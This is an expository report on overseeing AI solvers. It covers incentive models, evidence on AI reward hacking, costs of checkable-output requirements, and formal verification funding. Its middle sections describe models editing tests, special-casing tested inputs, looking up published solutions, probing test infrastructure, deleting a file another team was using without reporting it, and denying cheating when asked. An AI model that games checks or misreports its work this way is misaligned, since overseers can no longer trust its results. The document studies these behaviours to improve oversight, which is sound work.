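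Such rules make it harder to favor a friend, and outsiders can check whether an official followed them. But they exclude knowledge that an experienced person can't put into the formula. If the city ranked its mains only by breaks per kilometer, it would ignore an engineer who knew that a main that rarely broke was the hospital's only supply. The city could add hospitals to the formula, but someone would have to think of them first.

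### What carries over to AI solvers

A company that chooses and pays the evaluator of its own AI system gives that evaluator the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's factories gave their pollution auditors. A regulator or a group of customers could instead assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. This would work best for claims that someone can measure again, such as whether a program passes hidden tests. For strategic advice, there may be no one who can check the evaluators' work the way engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

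How customers pay also affects how much work experts do. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in laboratory experiments, participants playing doctors tended to overtreat when paid for each service and undertreat when paid a fixed amount per patient. Similarly, an AI company that charges per token earns more when its system does unnecessary work, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money when its system stops too early. In both cases, the customer may be unable to tell how much work the task needed.

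Second opinions carry over less well to AI, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A misleading X-ray that fools one copy may fool another, so asking a second copy could leave the error rate close to 28% instead of cutting it to 8%. If the city uses models from two different companies, it can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both the same cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong.

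Penalties and reputation have no direct equivalent for a model, because it has no income or career to lose. A court can fine the company that built the model, but the fine improves the model's work only if the company can find the fault and correct it through training. Rewarding the model for passing re-checks is closer to paying experts for accuracy, although the model may learn to pass the re-checks without doing better work. A good record also applies to only one version of a model, which the company may replace within months. The lack of a lasting reputation may matter less than it seems, because Balafoutas and Kerschbamer found no consistent evidence that reputation reduces fraud among human experts.

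Preregistration matters more for AI agents than for human researchers, because an agent can try a thousand analyses in an afternoon and report only the best one. It is also easier to enforce. A journal can't be sure that researchers haven't already looked at their data, but the city can withhold its repair records until the solver has submitted a plan. It can also hold back some of the records and run the finished analysis on them later.

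The main advantage of AI solvers is that they are easy to test. Gottschalk and colleagues had to send a patient to 180 dentists. The city could give a solver 1,000 invented pipe networks, each with a known cause of breaks, and count the wrong diagnoses. This works only if the solver can't tell the invented cases from real ones.

A human expert under cross-examination remembers earlier answers and can keep later ones consistent with them. The city can prevent a model from doing this by rewinding it before each question, as Guan and colleagues do, so that it can't see its earlier answers. Contradictions between its answers would then reveal a mistake that a human witness might have covered up.

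## When only the checkable part of the work improves

If the developer trained the city's AI system on those 1,000 invented pipe networks, its diagnoses would probably improve. But the score covers only diagnoses, so it wouldn't show whether the system had become better or worse at choosing remedies. Economists studied the same problem in human workers long before language models existed.

### A model of divided effort

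Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills in the tests. The model shows when the critics are right. It assumes the following:

- A worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer benefits from all of them.
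- The employer has a measure of some tasks, usually a noisy one, and no measure of others. Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward in proportion to the measure.
- The worker does some work even without a reward, because working is pleasant up to a point.
- The worker dislikes risk, so a noisy measure makes rewards more expensive for the employer.

What matters most is how the tasks compete for the worker's effort. Suppose the city hires a consultant to write the pipe report. An hour spent checking figures is worth $1,000 to the city, and an hour spent looking for other remedies, such as valves, is worth $3,000. The city can test the figures but can't tell how hard the consultant looked for other remedies. It adds a bonus for accurate figures, and each extra hour the consultant spends on them takes half an hour from the search:

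| | Fixed fee | Fee plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on figures | 5 | 9 |
| Hours on other remedies | 5 | 3 |
| Value to the city | $20,000 | $18,000 |

The consultant works two hours longer, and the city gets $2,000 less value even before it pays the bonus.

Let *m* be the value of one more hour on the measured task, *u* the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* the hours that the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. In the model, the best reward is

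(*m* − *ku*) / *d*,

where *d* is at least 1 and grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. Here *m* − *ku* is 1,000 − 0.5 × 3,000 = −500, so the formula tells the city to charge the consultant for accurate figures. The consultant could avoid that charge by making mistakes, which leaves no bonus as the best choice, however precisely the city can measure accuracy. A bonus would be worthwhile only if an hour on other remedies were worth less than $2,000. If careful figures made the search easier, *k* would be negative, and a bonus would improve both.

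Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that fixed pay is best in a more extreme case, where the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Even a tiny reward for the measured task would then lead the worker to spend every hour on it, making the job worthless. On fixed pay, the worker is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. They use this result to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner can measure when the builder finishes but not how careful the work is. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can monitor its quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

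A language model doesn't get tired, but it has a limited number of tokens for each task, and training strengthens whatever behavior raised its score. We need experiments to find out whether *k* is positive for AI systems, because the skills a model uses to write programs that pass their tests may also make those programs easier to read.

### Telling three failures apart

A rising score can hide different problems, and each leaves its own sign.

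| Failure | What happens | Recognizable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | The solver meets the checked requirements and ignores the others | Reviewers keep asking for the same kinds of correction, all outside the check |
| Reward hacking | The solver passes the check without meeting the requirement behind it | The work fails a new test of the same requirement |
| Persuasion | The work becomes more convincing without becoming more correct | Approval rises, but accuracy on cases with known answers doesn't |

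The first two are easy to confuse in software. If a program handles new inputs correctly but nobody can maintain it, the problem is neglect. If it works only on the test inputs, the solver has either hacked the tests or unintentionally fitted the program too closely to them.

### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with full human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

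METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and two had other quality problems. By METR's rough estimate, fixing a submission that had passed would take about 26 minutes, a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. Apart from errors in basic function, faults were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the other qualities. But four submissions is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards.

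The second study was larger and used the projects' own standards. In METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI systems.

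The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so an approval rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

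Neglect explains only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but they rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem, faults the tests should have caught. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after review.

The results don't suggest that training for tests makes the unchecked qualities worse, only that those qualities lag behind. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. In the model's terms, *k* was probably not positive overall for these systems. They are now more than a year old, and the gap may be smaller in their successors.

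### Tests that honest work can't pass

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know for certain that a solver cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the solver to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so a solver that obeys scores zero.

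On tasks in large software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from all others. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

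By late 2026 the link between capability and cheating had weakened. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December, with rates averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
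|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 63% is real. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The company keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

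A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere, and light auditing can miss most cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited all 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks, under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The average success rate was 41.5% when those attempts counted as successes and 26.1% when they didn't. Earlier audits of the same kind of task found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different models, which may explain some of the difference.

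Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace auditing its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on confessions or human readers by planting shortcuts in ordinary tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them.

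Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with no examples to copy, where the cheating rate was 70% after exposure to an accepted cheat and 32% without it.

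### Answers that persuade without being right

When the checker is a person, a solver can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed this in models that answered questions and wrote programs. After the models were trained to win human approval, evaluators accepted their wrong answers and programs more often.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to detect this problem. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, and reviewers approve 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After training, 50 answers are still right, but reviewers approve 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 50% to 70%, while the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 20% to 36%.

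The same researchers also rewarded models only for being right. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This is a drawback, as the legibility tax is, but a reviewer who is unsure has a reason to look again, whereas they would accept a wrong answer that convinced them.

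Written criteria don't remove the problem. The story-writing model that Motwani and colleagues trained learned to game a fixed rubric within a few hundred steps. A grader that applies the rubric item by item may keep giving higher marks as this happens. To notice the gaming, a developer needs a judgment from outside the rubric, such as readers' choices between earlier and later stories.

### Hidden and changing checks

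In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests cut successful reward hacking to nearly zero. This was partly inevitable, because a model can hardly pass a contradictory test that it can't see, so the result doesn't show that models became less willing to cheat. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped the models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but not those that used other methods.

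A solver in training can learn a hidden check from its scores alone, so the check also has to change. Kirchner and colleagues trained a new checker in every round, and their checkers became harder to fool. Developers could also replace a rubric every few hundred steps. When several agents work together, Vaid's results suggest removing a rejected cheat from the shared record, since labeling it as rejected doesn't stop other agents from copying it.

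None of this stops an agent from neglecting the parts of the work that aren't checked. The agent in METR's first study never saw the tests, and the work that passed them still had serious faults in documentation, formatting and test coverage.

### Full reviews at random

Someone has to review the whole work at least sometimes to catch neglect. Suppose the solver ignores cheaper remedies in every report, and the city's engineers fully review one report in ten, chosen at random. The chance that none of the first 30 reports is reviewed is only 4% (0.9³⁰). Random re-checks were also part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution reports more truthful.

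The developer can also use random reviews to adjust the reward. If experts review one in ten reports and each review counts ten times, the unchecked qualities get the same average weight in training as if experts reviewed every report, at a tenth of the cost. But this makes the training signal noisier, and reviewers' inconsistency adds to the noise. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted.

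Models can do some of the reading. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large software projects, where a human reviewer would also need the most time.

### Separate tasks and separate grades

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The employer can then strongly reward the measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others. The city could have one AI system calculate break rates and costs, under strict tests, and another propose remedies for engineers to compare. This works only if the tasks can be separated. If a program's speed and readability depend on the same lines, they can't be assigned to different solvers.

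When a task can't be split, different qualities of the work can still be graded separately. METR's first study recorded function, tests, documentation and formatting separately, which showed where passing work fell short. Grading the extra qualities doesn't guarantee that they improve, because a solver can also learn to raise those grades without doing better work. Neither splitting tasks nor grading qualities separately has strong evidence from AI training behind it.

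### Less pressure to pass

The most direct remedy implied by the model is to reward the measured task less. For AI, most of the evidence comes from changing a task's conditions rather than the reward in training. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%. When agents could give up by flagging a faulty task for a human, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

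Stricter instructions reduce cheating unevenly. On the short problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain when a test was faulty, rather than to pass all tests, cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the large projects, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. In Kouremetis's tests, a list of prohibited behaviors with a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so banning known tricks can lead models to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

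### Comparing checked and unchecked results over time

A developer can track the pass rate alongside the results of full reviews. If the pass rate climbs and the review results don't, the check is becoming a worse guide to quality. METR's second study made this comparison across model releases and found that maintainer approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The estimate is fragile, because when METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

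Such trends take many reviews to detect. If reviewers accept about half of the work, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change between two periods, at the 5% significance level, requires roughly 390 reviews in each. A developer whose system does thousands of tasks a week can collect that many. The city, with a handful of reports a year, would have to pool its reviews with those of other cities. Each city would also need to include some work of known quality, so that a change in the reviewers' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the solver.

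## Measuring the loss of capability

To measure how much better a solver would do with no checking requirement, someone has to run it with and without the requirement. Full reviews can reveal that the unchecked parts of the work are falling behind, but they don't measure this difference.

### A fair comparison

1. Choose tasks as hard as the real work, before asking which of them suit the check.
2. Run the same solver on every task with and without the requirement, giving it equally clear instructions and the same budget. If certificates use a third of the tokens, the solver without the requirement should be free to spend those tokens on a second attempt.
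3. Grade both sets of answers by something other than the check, such as known answers.
4. Record each result as right, wrong, refused or unfinished, and keep them all in the total.

In a hypothetical example, a city asks an AI system for 1,000 repair plans. If the plans don't have to be checkable, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If they do, 820 are right, 140 are wrong, and the system fails to deliver the other 40 because it can't make them checkable. The share of requested plans that are right falls from 90% to 82%, a loss of 8 points. Counting only the finished plans would understate the loss as 4.6 points, because 85.4% of those are right.

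A single accuracy figure still hides some of what the city pays. It should record four costs separately:

| Cost | What to record |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Wrong answers in each run |
| Dropped problems | Tasks that the solver completes only without the requirement |
| Extra computation | Tokens or processor time for solving, certifying and checking |
| Delay | Time until someone can use the answer |

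### Puzzles that need a proof of "no"

The longest experience with such costs comes from *SAT solvers*. These programs take a list of conditions on variables that are either true or false, and look for values that meet all the conditions. If the solver finds such values, they are the certificate. If it answers that there are none, it needs a proof. Take these four conditions, called clauses:

- *x* or *y*
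- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

A proof is a list of further clauses. The checker tests each one by assuming it is false and working out what the earlier clauses then force. Here the first line of the proof is "*x*". If *x* were false, the first two clauses would force *y* to be both true and false, so *x* must be true. The last two clauses then force the same contradiction, and the proof is complete. DRAT, the format that became standard, also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some that don't follow from the old ones, provided they can't make a solvable puzzle unsolvable.

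Solvers compete in regular events such as the SAT Competition, which began requiring proofs in 2013 for its tracks on unsolvable puzzles and extended the requirement to every entrant in the main track in 2020, according to its *Certified UNSAT* (2020). In 2025 a solver had 5,000 seconds per puzzle and the checking software had 45,000, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues' *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (2025). If the checker ran out of time, the puzzle counted as unsolved. An unsolved puzzle counts as twice the time limit, or 10,000 seconds, under the scoring rule in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, so a solver gains nothing by skipping hard ones. Codel and colleagues put checking time at roughly the same as solving time.

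### Techniques that the format kept out

That average leaves out methods, such as parity reasoning, that solvers didn't use because they couldn't produce proofs for them. Suppose an even number of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are true, and an odd number of *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄. Adding the two conditions cancels *x*₂ and *x*₃, so exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₄ is true. This is one step for the solver, but a DRAT proof has to express it in clauses. Without extra variables, a parity condition on three variables takes four clauses, and one on 20 variables takes 524,288. Adding variables greatly reduces the number of clauses, but the proofs are still long.

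Gocht and Nordström (2022), in *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, used a format whose steps are equations and inequalities. The first condition becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 2*y*, where *y* is a new variable, and the checker can add two such equations directly. They compared the formats on 39 puzzles:

| | Average solving time | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|
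| No proof | 0.01 s | – |
| DRAT | 2.72 s | 1,092 s |
| New format | 0.02 s | 1.29 s |

Gocht and Nordström had picked puzzles that parity reasoning could solve and the 2020 competition winner couldn't, so this result is close to a best case for parity reasoning. On a set of cryptographic puzzles, it didn't help their solver. But the competition's main track required proofs, which had kept out solvers that depended on parity reasoning. Gocht and Nordström warned that this requirement, though it had done the field much good, risked becoming a barrier to better solvers.

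The other main loss was the ability to exploit symmetry. Suppose a solver has to put five pigeons in four holes, one to a hole. The holes are interchangeable, so it can assume that the first pigeon goes in the fourth hole. Without that assumption, it may repeat the same failed search with the holes relabeled. The assumption doesn't follow from the conditions, but if a solution existed, swapping two holes would turn it into one where the assumption holds. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025) explains that DRAT can justify using one symmetry, but that nobody knows whether or how it can justify using the others after that. Other kinds of optimization software exploit symmetry by default, while SAT solvers mostly did not.

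A format published in 2023 could express all such arguments, but it used numbers with as many binary digits as there were variables. The 2025 version replaced those numbers with helper variables, so writing the proof slows the program by only a constant factor. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) presents a second approach, which keeps proofs short by using symmetry only to fix the values of individual variables. On 67 of 5,344 puzzles from past competitions, a solver using this method finished in about a second, while the same solver without it ran out of time after 5,000 seconds.

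SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that a solver combined with a symmetry program won the 2026 main track. In *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) improved one solver's competition score by 22% on the 2025 puzzles and by 12% on an older collection. Those figures roughly indicate what solvers had been missing, but the technique is new, so solvers might not have gained as much in earlier years.

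The competition now has an experimental track for solvers whose methods can't yet produce certificates. These solvers win an award only if they beat one of the top three main-track solvers. Anyone who imposes a checking requirement could add a similar unchecked track to see when the requirement is excluding something valuable.

Some comparisons don't isolate the performance lost to proofs. In 2026, SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, entered a parallel solver both with and without proof checking during the run. The checked version did much worse, but it also used a different underlying solver. In SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a formally verified checker added less than 20% to the running time compared with an unverified checker. That figure covers only the extra time needed for a more trustworthy check.

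### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that no one can divide all the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither group contains a triple. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof.

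*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes repeating the check with a formally verified program. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor-days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and verifying it took 2,608. Conversion and verification together took nearly seven times as long as regenerating the proof. The detailed version filled 389 terabytes, but the verified checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

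### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Language models can lose accuracy from much milder requirements. Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a format with named fields such as "reasoning" and "answer", so that a program can find each part. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested the effect on GSM8K's school word problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON, fields left open | JSON, fields specified |
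|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses may come from unreadable output rather than worse reasoning. Software couldn't read 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on this test, which could explain most of its drop. The figure was only 0.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its loss needs another explanation. On a different task, that model always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before it had reasoned. A fixed format improved accuracy on some classification tasks.

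In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from the company .txt, Kurt objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't specify which tool, and it contained no mention of JSON or the required fields. With better prompts and an enforced format, Llama 3 8B scored 78% on GSM8K, compared with 77% for free text. Its scores were also higher with the enforced format on two other tasks (77% vs. 73% and 44% vs. 41%).

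The company sells software for enforcing formats, but its criticism of the prompts is sound. Its claim that structure improves performance is weaker. One of the tasks had only 150 questions, so a four-point gain means six more correct answers. Tam and colleagues had found mixed results with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, when software enforced the fields. The model lost about three points on GSM8K and gained three on another task.

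Later tests suggest that the loss of capability depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model scored about 89% whatever the format, while a smaller Haiku model lost 36 points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. A developer who tests a requirement only on easy tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't reduce capability.

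There is less agreement about how the harm arises. *The Format Tax* (2026) found losses in every open-weight model it tested but not in recent closed ones. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and enforcing it with software added little. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, ran small models on the same problems with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of answers in valid form from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The format had room only for the answer, so losing the space to reason may explain the drop. Answers that were valid in form but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total, so anyone who took valid form as a sign of quality would have been misled.

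### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A solver's reasoning is hard to follow when it mixes languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training reward for staying in one language. To measure how the reward affected capability, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained with the reward kept its language consistent, while the other mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this small loss to make the reasoning more readable.

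*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar test with a small model that was supposed to reason in the user's language. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed the language reward, but the model then answered every question in English. Judged on accuracy alone, this version would have looked better, even though many of its users couldn't read its answers.

### Solving first and certifying afterwards

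The main way to avoid losing accuracy is to let the solver work freely and ask for the checkable version afterwards. When Tam and colleagues had models answer in prose and then convert the answer to a fixed format, most did about as well as with prose alone. In *Capacity, Not Format*, adding the structure later recovered 80–87% of the accuracy that weaker models had lost. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do both in one pass. They let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger word, then enforce the format. Kim and Lee's method also separates solving from rewriting, using a translator to rewrite the finished solution for a weaker checker.

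SAT solvers have less freedom because their proof records the search, so they have to write it as they go. A user can still run the solver without a proof first, then rerun it with one if the answer matters.

Certifying an answer afterwards fails when no certificate exists, as with the question of which part of a city should get new pipes first. It also fails when the certificate is too long to use. *Decomposing Hard SAT Instances with Metaheuristic Optimization* (2023) notes that a proof can be exponentially larger than the puzzle, and that checking the proof can take longer than solving the puzzle. The solver may also be unable to find the certificate. The small model that Amit and colleagues trained, for example, at first couldn't prove many of its correct answers.

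An overseer who rejects every uncertified answer also loses the correct ones. Labeling uncertified answers as unchecked keeps them available, but someone then has to decide how much to rely on each one.

### When the requirement pays for itself

If the check on the 1,000 invented repair plans catches 90% of the wrong ones and accepts every right one, it stops 126 of the 140 wrong plans. The other 14 get through, compared with 100 when nobody checks. An engineer has to redo the 126 rejected plans and the 40 missing ones, which costs $33,200 at $200 each, including the delay. Computing and checking add $5 per plan, or $5,000. The city therefore pays $38,200 to avoid 86 wrong plans, so the requirement is worthwhile if a wrong plan costs more than about $444.

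In general, let *e*₀ be the share of tasks with wrong answers without the requirement and *e* the share with it. Let *u* be the share with no checkable answer, *s* the share of wrong answers that the check catches, *h* the cost of redoing a task, and *c* the extra cost per task. The break-even cost of a wrong answer is

(*h*(*es* + *u*) + *c*) / (*e*₀ − *e*(1 − *s*)).

The last column below is for a system that solves first and certifies afterwards. Its error rate stays at 10%, it still can't certify 4% of plans, and the extra cost rises to $10 per plan.

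| Wrong plans caught | Break-even, solving in checkable form | Break-even, certifying afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $444 | $400 |
| 50% | $900 | $560 |
| 25% | Never | $920 |

If the check catches only 25% of wrong plans, requiring solutions in checkable form lets 105 wrong plans through, five more than with no requirement and no check. The check has to catch about 29% just to make up for the accuracy lost to the requirement.

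## Funding tools and libraries for verification

The $5 per plan that the city pays for certificates and checks covers running the checking program, but not writing it. A proof about software needs much more preparation, including a formal description of the processor, a library of basic facts, a specification language and a proof checker. Later projects can reuse all of these, but the first would have to pay for them in full.

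### Why nobody wants to pay first

Suppose, using fictional figures, that a formal model of a processor costs $2 million and verifying one program with it costs another $200,000. Ten software projects would each gain $500,000 from a proof. A project acting alone would spend $2.2 million to gain $500,000, so none starts. Together they would spend $4 million and gain $5 million. Each project would have $300,000 of its gain left after paying for its own proof, so seven projects would be enough to justify the model. But each would rather wait for the others to pay for the model and then use it for free.

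*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* illustrates the free-rider problem with OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library. Everyone who uses it would benefit from a verified version, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost. AI can make the proofs cheaper, but any one organization may still lack a strong reason to pay for them.

When a shared tool exists, even competitors use it. Aeneas translates programs from the language Rust into Lean. De Moura reports that Microsoft uses it to verify its main cryptographic library, and that an engineer at Google used it to prove that an image decoder never reads outside a certain array. Work on one project can also improve the tools for the next. The company Cryspen verified the core of Signal's new code for resisting quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that this work improved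 hax, another tool for verifying Rust, and its formal models of Rust's libraries.

A formal model can be useful before anyone finishes a proof. Amazon has a Lean model of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. The model is about a tenth the size of the production code, and every night Amazon compares their outputs on about 100 million random inputs.

Mathlib is the largest example of reuse in mathematics. By May 2026 more than 750 people had contributed to its 270,000 theorems, and De Moura estimated that it needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could start from this library.

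Other areas have no such foundation. Banks and governments still run many programs in COBOL, an old language that each vendor extended differently, so each version needs its own formal description. Researchers who attempted one in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of COBOL. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify, and the proof of seL4 does not cover its version for multi-core processors.

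Archives of resolved forecasts are also a shared good. It takes about 165 resolved questions to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one. If each city has one pipe report with three questions, 55 cities would have to pool their records to reach that number.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

The safety argument for building such tools early goes beyond software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical guarantee about its effects. This takes three components:

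- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the pumps for one of the city's water tanks. The specification is that the water level stays within 20 cm of its target. In the world model, changes in demand move the level by at most 10 cm an hour, and the pumps always respond as instructed. The system corrects half of any deviation each hour.

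The certificate is the 20 cm band. If the level starts anywhere inside it, the deviation an hour later is at most 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20 cm, so the level is still inside the band. The same calculation applies to every later hour and every pattern of demand that the model allows, so the level never leaves the band.

Real systems need more elaborate versions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Nobody could write the certificate by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but AI could search for one and a small, trusted program could check it.

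Early funding matters because AI systems are improving faster than the means of checking them. Ammann points out that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If a city wants an AI system to run its pumps before the verification tools exist, it has to trust the system without checking it or do without it.

### The main programs

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the program, which originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

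The program has since given up part of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop the necessary machine learning. AI companies seemed likely to produce many of those capabilities anyway, so ARIA moved the money to open-source tools. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Funding such tools today therefore mostly helps defend software and contributes only indirectly to controlling powerful AI.

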